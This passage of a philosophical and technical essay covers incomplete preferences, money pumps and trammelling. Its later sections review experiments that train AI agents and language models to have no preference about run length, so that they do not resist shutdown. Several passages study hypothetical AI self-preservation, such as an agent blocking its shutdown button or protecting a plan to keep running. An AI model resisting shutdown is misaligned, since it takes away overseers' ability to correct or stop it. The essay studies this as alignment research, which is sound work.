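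Thornley also argued that the post might be more about the value of commitment than about incomplete preferences. Commitments can help a short-sighted agent whose preferences are complete. Suppose the musician can choose law at full salary or law at $10,000 less. With probability 0.6, the worse job leads to an offer that pays more than either, and with probability 0.4 it leads nowhere. If she is short-sighted, she takes the full salary and probably misses the better offer. A designer could prevent this by committing her to the worse job, although she has no gap to fill. (Whether this would be worth the risk depends on how much she would gain from the better offer and how much she would lose without it.)

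### Trades the agent cannot foresee

Thornley had anticipated the reply that real agents are sometimes short-sighted and so can't always follow the Caprice Rule. Wentworth made a related objection, that the rule requires an agent to know in advance which offers it will get. Even an agent that plans ahead may not know this. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

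Thornley extended his rule by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose the musician has the ordinary law job (A) and can swap it for the clarinet (B). If she does, there is a 50% chance that she will be offered the better-paid law job (A+) in exchange for the clarinet. She predicts that, if offered that swap, she would accept it with probability p. Taking the clarinet now therefore amounts to a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If she prefers either the lottery or A, she chooses the one she prefers. If she has a gap between them, she may choose either.

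If she is sure that she would take the better-paid job, her totals for the lottery are 9 with music at ½ and 16.5 with music at 2, compared with 10 and 13 for law. Neither option has the higher total at both rates, so she has a gap and may stay in law. If the chance of the second offer is above 75%, the lottery has the higher total at both rates, and she has to take the clarinet.

Another commenter objected that staying in law would still be a mistake at 50%. If she leaves and takes the better-paid job whenever she can, half the time she gets something she prefers to her present job, and otherwise she gets something she finds incomparable to it. Thornley answered that an agent who always preferred such gambles would have cyclic preferences, which is the problem Francis and Gustafsson found with the same principle. He also thought the musician could reasonably care that a gamble that probably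 leaves her a clarinettist gives up something she values about law.

Wentworth more broadly doubted decision trees, especially small ones. He suspected that Thornley's counterexamples worked because a small tree leaves out most possible trades, in effect giving them zero probability. He expected such cases to matter much less in a world with many more chances to trade. He also observed that the agents in the counterexamples were indifferent between keeping their original preferences and completing them.

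In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen flatly rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps lead to dominated strategies. The theorems apply to trees of any finite size, so the size of the tree is probably not the main issue. But in a rich environment, avoiding dominated strategies can restrict what an agent with gaps does. On John and David's 80 evenings, every undominated policy involves always accepting anchovy for mushroom, always accepting pepperoni for anchovy, or both, so an agent that follows one of these policies acts as if it had filled at least one gap. A commenter therefore suggested that the Caprice Rule also completes preferences, but lazily, one decision at a time. Thornley accepted that something like this could happen, but said the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time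 or never happen.

He also conceded that indifference to completion was a problem for his own proposal. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, since losing it could lead the agent to choose Y. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to keep the gap, because if it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which is acceptable by its present standards. But it has no reason to pay for completion either. If completing its preferences costs a dollar and the Caprice Rule already protects it, the agent would do better to keep the dollar and make the same choices.

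### Designers and selection

Thornley accepted a more limited version of Wentworth and Lorell's result and called it a "cool result in its own right". In this version, a far-sighted designer can sometimes give a short-sighted agent a better distribution of outcomes by completing its preferences. The designer needs to know roughly which trades the agent will face and has to judge the results by the agent's original preferences. Coherence arguments were supposed to establish the stronger claim that advanced agents would see for themselves that they had to become utility maximisers.

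A designer may also have a reason to leave gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley's abstract for *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training AI agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that they don't try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Agents would get less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Wentworth doubted that this kind of approach could work. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), he argued that incomplete preferences tend to complete themselves, and that a one-dimensional reward signal presumably can't encourage a gap. By a gap he meant that the agent won't give up either option to get the other, and he explicitly did not mean that it chooses between them at random. Thornley's reward scheme encourages an agent to vary its choices, so it doesn't directly answer Wentworth's doubt.

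Selection can complete an agent's preferences without anyone intending it, even if the agent never notices a loss. If agents that miss better offers earn less and disappear, the survivors may well behave as if their preferences were complete. But selection, unlike John and David's contract, isn't guided by the agent's original preferences. If musicians competed only on income, those who always chose the better-paid career would do best, even if both members of the committee would have preferred another arrangement.

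## Which completion an agent would adopt

Suppose the musician does complete her preferences, either because of money pumps or because of a contract between the members of her committee. She then needs a particular ranking of law and the clarinet. Let A be the law job, B the clarinet job, and A− and B− the same jobs paying $10,000 a year less. She prefers A to A− and B to B−, and has a gap between each law job and each clarinet job.

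### Thirteen complete rankings

Four options can be completely ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed. Thirteen of these rankings keep both of the musician's strict preferences, and six of the thirteen have no ties. The last column shows how many points of comfort a point of music would have to be worth to produce each ranking, assuming $10,000 a year is worth one point of comfort in either career.

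| Ranking, best first | Ties | Value of a point of music |
|---|---|---|
| A, A−, B, B− | 0 | Below 5/6 |
| A, B, A−, B− | 0 | Between 5/6 and 1 |
| B, A, B−, A− | 0 | Between 1 and 7/6 |
| B, B−, A, A− | 0 | Above 7/6 |
| A, B, B−, A− | 0 | None |
| B, A, A−, B− | 0 | None |
| A, A− ∼ B, B− | 1 | Exactly 5/6 |
| B, B− ∼ A, A− | 1 | Exactly 7/6 |
| A ∼ B, A−, B− | 1 | None |
| A ∼ B, B−, A− | 1 | None |
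| A, B, A− ∼ B− | 1 | None |
| B, A, A− ∼ B− | 1 | None |
| A ∼ B, A− ∼ B− | 2 | Exactly 1 |

All thirteen rankings protect her from money pumps. Each ranking lets us number the options, with higher numbers for better ones. If she reasons backwards through any finite decision tree, she values each choice point at the highest number she can reach from it, so she ends up with an option that has the highest number in the tree. Since A always has a higher number than A−, she never takes A− when she could have had A.

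The rankings can still lead the agent to different careers. The first in the table puts every law job above every clarinet job, while the fourth puts every clarinet job above every law job. The number of possible rankings also grows quickly, from 63 with three salaries for each career to more than eight million with ten.

In 1930, Edward Szpilrajn published the general result that every strict partial order, meaning a transitive relation in which nothing ranks above itself, has an extension that ranks every pair. For a finite set of options, the proof builds the extension as follows.

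1. Choose a gap between two options, X and Y, and put X above Y.
2. Put X and everything above it above Y and everything below it, as transitivity requires.
3. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require Y to have been above X already, and then there would have been no gap.
4. Repeat until no gaps remain.

Infinite sets also require a form of the axiom of choice.

Step 1 could equally have put Y above X, so for any gap, some completions fill it one way and some the other. Coherence therefore doesn't determine how any single gap is filled, but filling one gap can determine how others must be filled. If the musician puts A− above B, for example, transitivity puts both law jobs above both clarinet jobs.

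### What coherence rules out

The other 62 rankings fail because they drop or reverse one of her strict preferences. If the musician came to prefer A− to A, her new ranking might be coherent. But coherence arguments measure losses by the preferences an agent already has, and by hers, choosing to earn less for the same job is a loss.

She also can't coherently fill every gap with indifference. If A ∼ B and B ∼ A−, then Transitivity implies A ∼ A−, which contradicts her preference for the higher salary. At most two of her four gaps can become indifference, and this happens only when a point of music is worth exactly one point of comfort. So an agent can't complete her preferences by treating all incomparable options as equally good if the options remain incomparable after small changes.

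Her attitudes to gambles narrow the choice further. A coin toss between A and B− has the same total as a coin toss between A− and B at every rate, so she is indifferent between them. If she keeps this indifference and satisfies Independence, the pay cut must matter equally in both careers. That excludes the six rankings marked "None". She then only has to settle the rate, which can be anything between ½ and 2. Coherence can't narrow this range, because the range just describes the gaps she started with.

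### The order in which choices arrive

Which completion an agent adopts could depend on the order of its choices. Suppose two musicians, Ines and Petra, both have the preferences above. Neither knows what offers are coming, and both follow Thornley's policy of never choosing an option after turning down one they prefer to it.

Ines hears first from the law firm and accepts. The orchestra then offers her a place, and since she has no preference between the two, she stays at the firm. Petra hears first from the orchestra, accepts, and later turns down the law firm. Some years later, each loses her job and has to choose between A− and B−.

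| | Ines | Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down | B | A |
| May not take | B− | A− |
| Takes | A− | B− |

Ines and Petra started with the same gaps in their preferences, but when choosing between the same two jobs, Ines now acts as if she ranked law higher and Petra as if she ranked the clarinet higher. If the law offer were another $10,000 lower, Ines would still have to take it over B−, so she would give up money to avoid a job she doesn't consider worse. Each woman sticks to one side because of the policy, but which side depends only on the order of the offers.

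Trammelling occurs when an agent's earlier choices narrow its later ones, so that it acts as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen asks how much trammelling would occur for an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule that rejects plans worse than ones the agent could have followed earlier. Petersen counts it as trammelling when repeated choice shrinks the set of options that the rule permits. The results depend on what the agent knows about its future choices.

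| What the agent knows | Does trammelling occur? |
|---|---|
| It knows the whole decision tree, or has probabilities for its possible branches. | No |
| It is unaware of some later choices, but they involve no new outcomes. | No |
| It is unaware of some later choices, and they involve new outcomes. | Sometimes, within a limit |

The first answer rests on a conceptual argument that Petersen developed with Eric Chen, using Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes. Petersen and Chen imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could have gone either way, and walking towards the hay doesn't give it a preference for hay. An agent that knows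 its decision tree likewise chooses a whole plan at the start, and its later steps only carry out that plan.

Ines is in the last of the three situations. When she chose between A and B, she had no idea that A− and B− would ever be on offer. Petersen proves a limit on trammelling in such cases, assuming that no chance events occur and that both preference and comparability are transitive. The options then fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. However many choices the agent has faced, it remains free to choose between the best options of the different classes when these are available. The four jobs form two classes, so Ines would still be free to choose between A and B if both came up again.

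The assumption about comparability is strong. The musician can compare a law job that scores 15 for comfort with both the ordinary law job and the clarinet, but she can't compare those two with each other. So comparability isn't transitive for her once the full range of salaries is considered. The same is true of anyone who would give up some of one end for a large enough gain in another. So the limit applies mainly to agents for whom no amount of one thing makes up for another, and most people with several ends aren't like that.

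### Does a planner complete its preferences at the start?

Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the outset, when an agent following the rule somehow picks one of the permitted plans. From then on, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought it didn't matter that nobody could predict which complete preferences these would be. If an agent's preferences drifted towards completeness over many years, we would call that trammelling even if we couldn't predict where they would end up.

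Petersen replied that a complete ranking would often predict the agent's behavior wrongly. Suppose the musician chooses a job for each half of her working life. In the first half she can have ordinary law (A) or a better-paid clarinet job (B+), and in the second, better-paid law (A+) or the ordinary clarinet job (B). She values a career by adding up its halves, so law followed by the clarinet is worse than the clarinet followed by law. The other three careers are all permissible.

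- Law in both halves (A, then A+).
- The clarinet, then law (B+, then A+).
- The clarinet in both halves (B+, then B).

A complete ranking that permitted all three would have to give them equal totals, so A would have to be worth as much as B+, and A+ as much as B. Since A+ is worth more than A, B would then be worth more than B+. But B+ is worth more than B. So no complete ranking of this additive kind permits everything that her incomplete preferences permit.

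But Wentworth's claim was about what the agent does, and each of these careers fits some complete ranking. Law in both halves is best if a point of music is worth less than 5/6 of a point of comfort, the mixed career is best between 5/6 and 7/6, and the clarinet in both halves is best above 7/6. Szpilrajn's method shows that whenever no available plan is better than the one an agent follows, some completion puts the agent's plan at the top. A commenter concluded that if some agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behavior, one might as well build that agent.

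Petersen seems right about what the rule permits before the agent chooses, and Wentworth about what an observer would see afterwards. The rule doesn't determine the completion on either account. It leaves three careers open, and whatever leads the musician to choose one, even a coin toss, also determines which completions her life will fit.

Wentworth then proposed a behavioral test. An agent shows a gap between two kinds of outcome if it won't spend resources to switch from either kind to the other, but will spend them to get a better outcome of the same kind. He asked whether capable agents that follow Petersen's rule would keep passing this test, because Thornley's proposal for AI agents that don't resist shutdown seems to require that they do. An agent that starts a plan to keep running might then protect that plan. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to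 prevent this, and pointed to the other requirements in Thornley's proposal.

Thornley answered that trammelling can turn gaps into strict preferences but can't overturn strict preferences that the agent already has. Suppose an agent immediately loses one unit of utility by blocking the shutdown button, but raises its chance of a longer run from 10% to 90%. For any given shutdown time, the agent ends up with one unit less than if it had left the button alone. Thornley would train it to prefer leaving the button alone in every such comparison, so there is no gap for trammelling to fill. This reply depends on the loss of utility, and a commenter objected that the agent might lose nothing by blocking the button, for example if it had spare computing time.

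### Bargains, draws and caution

If the completion comes from a deal between committee members, it depends on which trades they expect. In the pizza contract, John's veto lapses for certain and David's lapses with probability 1/3. If the pair had the same tastes but instead expected 60 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, David's veto would lapse for certain and John's with probability 1/3, which would produce a different ranking.

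The completion also depends on the members' bargaining power. The musician's two members value a point of music at ½ and at 2 points of comfort. If they agree to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, and the first has weight w, the committee values a point of music at 2 − 1.5w points of comfort. The musician becomes a lawyer if w is above two thirds and a clarinettist if it is lower. Every weight gives a coherent agent. The actual weight would presumably depend on what each member could get without a deal, or on how long each could hold out.

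She could also draw a rate at random, once, and keep it. Coherence requires only that the result be a completion, so a draw that gives law a 99% chance is as coherent as a fair one.

Economists sometimes fill gaps in a preference ranking by adding an axiom. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) starts with a decision maker who can't rank some pairs of options but has to choose anyway. The paper derives a complete ranking from consistency conditions and an axiom called Caution. When a choice is difficult, the decision maker judges each option by the worst payoff that seems reasonable for it.

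If the musician applied this idea to her exchange rates, the result would depend on her unit of measurement. Measured in points of comfort, law's lowest total is 10 and the clarinet's is 7, so the cautious choice is law. In points of music, law's lowest total is 6.5 and the clarinet's is 9.5, so the cautious choice is the clarinet. Both units describe the same exchange rates, and her preferences don't determine which one to use. Even an agent that accepted the extra axiom would still need some other basis for choosing between the careers.

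### Commitment and deliberation

These ways of choosing a completion all look arbitrary from the musician's own point of view. Some philosophers think she can do better by making up her mind. According to Raz, whose view Luke Elson discusses in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, a person's reasons normally rule out some options and leave several others eligible, and the person then simply chooses one. On this view the musician can become a clarinettist without ever ranking the clarinet above law. Her choice settles what she does this time but leaves her preferences incomplete.

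Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, thinks that the will can also create reasons. A person creates these "will-based" reasons by committing to some feature of an option, whereas "given" reasons come from facts outside the will. When given reasons leave two careers on a par, a person may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else with the same given reasons may commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer. A third person may drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, so rationality doesn't require a commitment, let alone a particular one.

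Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need someone else to receive it. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang argues that commitments between lovers create the special reasons they have, rather than just triggering reasons that already existed. Commitment also differs from resolute choice, because it need not depend on what the person did before and doesn't bind her afterwards, so she can withdraw it a moment later.

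This makes commitment a poor defence against money pumps. Suppose the musician commits to the clarinet and gives up A for B, then loses heart, commits to comfort, and takes A−. On Chang's account she may have followed her strongest reasons at both steps, yet she is $10,000 a year worse off than if she had kept A. Her commitment protects her only as long as something else keeps her from abandoning it.

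Elson doubts that the will can create reasons in this way. A promise creates a reason by adding a new fact, that there is a promise to keep, whereas a will-based reason would change the force of facts that stay the same. Chang argues for such reasons by observing that people often keep deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better, and that this seems rational. She suggests that they are creating reasons. Elson offers a more ordinary explanation. He once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance policy, kept searching, and then bought that same policy. The extra search had some value even though it didn't change his choice, because it made him more confident that he wasn't making a mistake.

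Elson agrees with Broome that incommensurability is vagueness, and thinks that a person may choose any option that is best on at least one candidate ranking. If reasons depend on desires, she can influence her future ranking by changing what she wants, though not very reliably. Someone who moves to the countryside may grow to love it or come to hate the commute, and which happens may depend on whether an obnoxious neighbour takes the same train. In this case ordinary psychological change completes her preferences, and an accident can determine which completion she adopts.

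The most attractive possibility is that further thought would show the musician what the exchange rate should be. She wouldn't need an exact figure. If reflection convinced her that a point of music is worth at most 0.9 points of comfort, law would have the higher total at every remaining rate and she would prefer it, though she would still have a gap between the clarinet and the worse-paid law job. But then her reasons for valuing music less would determine which completion she adopted. Chang (2022) places her own subject under "substantive" rationality, which concerns how people respond to reasons. Coherence concerns how preferences fit together, and the musician's preferences would have been just as coherent if reflection had pushed the rate above 1.1.

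Gustafsson's view that a preference is only a disposition to rank, like a calculator's method for adding, makes Completeness easier to satisfy, but it doesn't help determine which completion an agent would adopt. Unlike two calculators that give different sums for the same numbers, two musicians whose methods use rates of 0.9 and 1.1 could disagree without an error in either method, and both would satisfy Completeness.

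His account also excludes some apparent completions. Suppose the musician would rank law higher if she thought about law first, and the clarinet higher if she thought about the clarinet first. She would always give a ranking when asked, but she has no stable disposition to rank either option higher. Ines and Petra may have been like this before their first offers arrived. It would be misleading to say that such an agent's preferences were complete all along, because her circumstances completed them.

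### Why she might not resist

As Thornley conceded, an agent has no reason to protect its gaps in the way it protects its preferences. This is true of the musician however someone proposes to fill her gaps, because maximizing by any completion leads to a result that is no worse, by her present preferences, than any other available to her. So she has no objection to any particular completion based on its result.

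Outsiders could therefore influence which completion she adopts. A law firm that wanted to recruit her could try to shift her exchange rate, and her present preferences between careers would give her a reason to resist only if the process required her to give up something she values or changed one of her strict preferences. She might also object to being manipulated, but that would be a further preference about how her preferences change.

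The process is also lopsided, because once the musician prefers law, she has a reason to keep that preference. An agent whose preferences change from time to time may therefore lose gaps without resistance and then resist getting them back. This could produce complete preferences in the long run even if coherence never required them. It differs from the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, where agents commit to a completion because they expect to gain from it. Here they need not gain anything, and the first influence to affect a gap may determine which preference replaces it.

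### What this means for final ends

The musician's case gives little support to the idea that the pressure towards complete preferences helps limit which final ends a rational agent can have. Whatever rate she adopts, she can go on wanting both comfort and music for their own sake. At a rate of 0.9 she becomes a lawyer, but she would still switch to the clarinet if law paid $10,000 a year less. Completing her preferences settles how much of one end she will give up for the other, without requiring her to drop either end or add a better one.

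Coherence doesn't exclude terrible ends either. An agent that wanted both cruelty and comfort could complete its preferences in the same thirteen ways. Chang holds that a person can't create a reason to murder by committing to it, but she attributes that limit to given reasons. Showing that some ends are irrational therefore requires an argument about those ends or the reasons for having them.

Ends like the companionship that Raz described may be an exception. If refusing to exchange companionship for money is essential to the end, a person who completed her preferences would have to give up part of what she valued. She could fill the gap in her preferences without accepting any exchange by ranking companionship above every sum of money, but that is still the kind of comparison Raz thinks such people reject. So requiring Completeness would conflict with ends that consist partly in not comparing,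 though it would leave an agent free to weigh all its other ends in any proportion.

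## Evidence from people and trained AI systems (2024–2026)

An observer cannot identify a preferential gap from a single choice. If the musician has to pick one job and picks law, she may prefer law, be indifferent, or have a gap. If she picks law about half the time over repeated choices, she probably has no strong preference, but she could still be indifferent, or she could value the careers almost equally and sometimes misjudge which she likes more. The observer also has to run the small-improvement test by raising the law salary and checking whether her choices change.

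The table lists four explanations for an even split between law (A) and the clarinet (B). For each explanation, it shows how often she would pick the first option in each pair. A+ is law with a better salary.

| Explanation | A or B | A+ or A | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, settled by a coin toss | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One complete ranking, with random errors | 50% | 99% | At least 99% |
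| A gap, settled by a coin toss | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Two complete rankings, each used half the time | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The second row assumes a common model of error, in which the agent gives each option a score, adds random noise and picks the option with the higher total. The comparison of A+ with A is needed because someone who hadn't noticed the raise would also keep choosing at random.

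This test can't distinguish a gap from a habit of switching between complete rankings, but a larger menu sometimes can. If the musician uses one exchange rate at a time, she will never choose teaching over both law and the clarinet, because no rate ranks it first. She might choose it if she has gaps and follows maximality.

### People dividing a budget

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a one-in-three chance of paying out. The other two had a combined chance of two in three, but the subjects didn't know how it was split between them. A computer drew new prices for every decision, and each person was paid for one decision, picked at random.

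Suppose someone picks allocation X when she can afford Y, and in another round picks Y when X would leave her with money to spare. Dembo and colleagues point out that a person who has complete preferences and always follows them will never reverse herself like this. Longer cycles, such as choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, are a sign that preferences are not transitive. These cycles can occur without a reversal if there are at least three accounts.

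Only 20 of the 154 people had no inconsistencies. Everyone else had at least one reversal, and the median across the group was four. Only 25 people had cycles that contained no reversal. Dembo and colleagues take the reversals as evidence of incompleteness, and the cycles without reversals as evidence against transitivity. They also measured how much a person's budgets would have to shrink to remove all her inconsistencies. The median was 3.6%, and for nine people in ten it was no more than about 14%.

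The reversals show that most of these people did not have complete preferences that they followed perfectly, but not whether their preferences were incomplete or imperfectly followed. Someone with complete preferences could reverse herself by misreading the graph or changing her mind, and we would expect small inconsistencies from either minor slips or narrow gaps in preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it never deliberately repeated a menu or sweetened an option. Offering the same budget many times would help separate them. Dembo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Karni and Vierø that greater incompleteness enlarges the set of undominated allocations in this kind of problem, so a person with wider gaps could spread her choices more widely.

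A comparison group of 168 people made the same decisions but knew that every account had a one-in-three chance. The median was four reversals in both groups, and their overall consistency did not differ significantly. If unsettled beliefs created gaps, as Nau's model allows, the people with less information should have reversed themselves more often than the comparison group.

One possible explanation is that people follow a rule when chances are unknown. Dembo and colleagues compared two types of rule. The first treats all three accounts as equally likely to pay, and the second gives a fixed weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs, much like the Caution axiom in the last section. The first type fitted 69 people better, the second fitted 66 better, and the two tied for the other 19. Both types produce complete rankings, so people with the same missing information seem to have acted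 on different completions, though few did so consistently.

Losses probably didn't push anyone towards either rule, because the subjects weren't offered a series of trades and didn't find out after each round which account had paid.

### Training an agent to have gaps

AI researchers have tried to create gaps deliberately. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) develops and tests a training method for the shutdown proposal that Thornley and Wentworth had debated. Under the proposal, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories (whole runs, from start to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

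Indifference between lengths wouldn't be enough, because any improvement to the longer run would make the agent prefer it, and the agent might then resist shutdown. POST requires a gap that no improvement can close, unlike the musician's gap between law and the clarinet.

The training method uses a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeatedly plays a small game on a grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. In round i, a coin of value c earns this reward:

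λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, choosing the short length again would multiply its reward by 0.9, and choosing the long one would multiply it by about 1.11. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected reward over two or more rounds chooses each length half the time and collects as much as it can in a run of that length.

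They evaluate agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, Neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks. They trained game-playing agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts, and tested them on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. In the table, "without DReST" refers to game-playing agents trained with a conventional reward and to the language models before fine-tuning.

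| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

DReST made every agent choose more randomly between lengths. It made the simple agents slightly less Useful but made the PPO and A2C agents more Useful on new grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the PPO and A2C agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

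### Gap or indifference?

An agent that chooses at random between run lengths could still be indifferent between them. Thornley and colleagues use the sweetening test to show that their agents aren't. The agents chose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 1, and they still did so when the coin in the long run was worth 2. But when both coins were in long runs, they reliably took the one worth 2. This is the pattern of a gap, except that the three choices came from agents trained separately on different grids, so no single agent made all three.

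The language models come closer, because one model answers all the prompts. In an example prompt, a short run can produce a policy memo that scores 7 or 6, and a long run can produce one that scores 10 or 8. On new prompts of this kind, the trained models split almost evenly between the best short result and the best long one. But a model that was indifferent between a short run that scores 7 and a long run that scores 10 could also split evenly on the example prompt. A direct test would remove the long run that scores 10 and check whether the same model splits evenly between the short run that scores 7 and the long run that scores 8.

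Even this result would be open to interpretation. DReST divides each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of the same length. An agent might similarly learn to compare each option with the best available option of its length. It would then be indifferent between the best short run and the best long run on every menu. Its preferences would be complete on each menu but would change between menus. Thornley and colleagues define preferences by choices, so they would count this as a gap. Someone who thinks of preferences as states that explain choices would need to know more about how the agent works.

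Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by m, so that a larger coin earned a larger reward. One coin was worth 1, and they varied the other from 0.01 to 100, training new agents for each value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. An agent with a Neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time. By their definition, it still has no preference, since it doesn't always choose the same length. One could also describe it as preferring the larger coin and often making mistakes.

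Wentworth proposed testing whether an agent will spend resources to switch from one kind of outcome to the other, which avoids some of these difficulties. Cullen and colleagues ran a version of this test with their language models. In one prompt, the model has to draft a speech and can spend time making a longer run more likely.

| Option | Chance of short run | Score if short | Chance of long run | Score if long | Average score |
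|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the chances | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

Changing the chances raises the average score but lowers the score at each length by a point. An agent with a gap between lengths should therefore leave the chances unchanged, if it won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that does so to a person who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. Their fuller argument also assumes Negative Dominance, the principle that Francis and Gustafsson reject.

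After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of changing the chances fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. This is good evidence that the training affected more than the choices it directly rewarded, since the training prompts involved no gambles. Llama, however, also became reluctant to change the chances when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. It may have learned to avoid interfering with shutdown in general, which would be a preference rather than a gap. Qwen didn't have this problem. The main test also only offered the models ways to make longer runs more likely, so a model that wanted to stop early would have passed it too. (The even split in the other prompts makes that unlikely.)

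### What the gaps cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents trained this way perform worse, and that the Usefulness measure doesn't register the loss. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect both coins. A conventionally trained agent usually presses the button. A DReST agent presses it half the time and still gets the maximum Usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with agents whose runs are equally long. If the designers put more coins within reach of the longer run, the DReST agent will still press the button half the time, so there is no limit to how much it can miss.

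Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not a person goes to jail, she will be richer if she hasn't paid. The argument ignores the effect of paying on whether she goes to jail, just as a DReST agent ignores the effect of its choices on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that Usefulness differs from the ordinary idea of being useful, and say that a measure based on total coins would reward agents for preferring longer runs. They rely on an earlier argument by Thornley that agents can be useful without giving anything up to influence when they shut down, and they plan to test it. The loss doesn't arise in tasks where the agent can't affect how long it runs, but it does in the speech example, where leaving the chances alone lowers the average score from 6.5 to 6. Whether this loss is worth accepting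 depends on how likely an agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that it would resist when it matters most need much more support.

The loss that Thorstad describes falls on the agent's designers, who wanted the coins, whereas a money pump leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. An agent that satisfies POST doesn't prefer the long run with more coins to the short run with fewer, so by its own standards it makes no mistake in taking the short one. The designers' wish for more coins gives them a reason to add the missing preference and determines what it should be, since they would train the agent to prefer whichever length brings in more coins.

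### Language models and forced choices

Researchers have also looked for structure in the preferences of language models that nobody trained to have gaps. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose between the items in every pair within a set, in both orders and under four wordings. The questions were which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

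Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the answers (the second row of the table at the start of this section). They rejected this explanation for nearly every model and task, and the inconsistencies remained when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

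They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several complete rankings. This model often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied widely. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's answers required only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of about 4.9.

Some of these moral rankings could reflect error, rather than the different values of the members of Wentworth's committee. Describing how OLMo 3 7B compares the populations of US cities also took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings. Each city has only one population, so those rankings presumably reflect different kinds of error.

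The method also cannot record that two options are incomparable. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or answer that they are picking at random. Their statistical model treats this as noise by assuming that the language model sometimes picks at random with equal odds. A refusal might mean that the options are incomparable for the model, but it might equally be a habit from safety training. To find out, researchers could take two options that a model chooses equally often and slightly improve one of them.

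Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, are more sceptical that these choices come from coherent rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of short stories for each model, which covered six levels of severity in two presentation orders. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first word or word fragment, so the models could not reason first.

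| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts at least half of the answers for every pair | 36 |
| One ranking predicts at least 90% of the answers for every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of complete rankings fits the probabilities | 13 |

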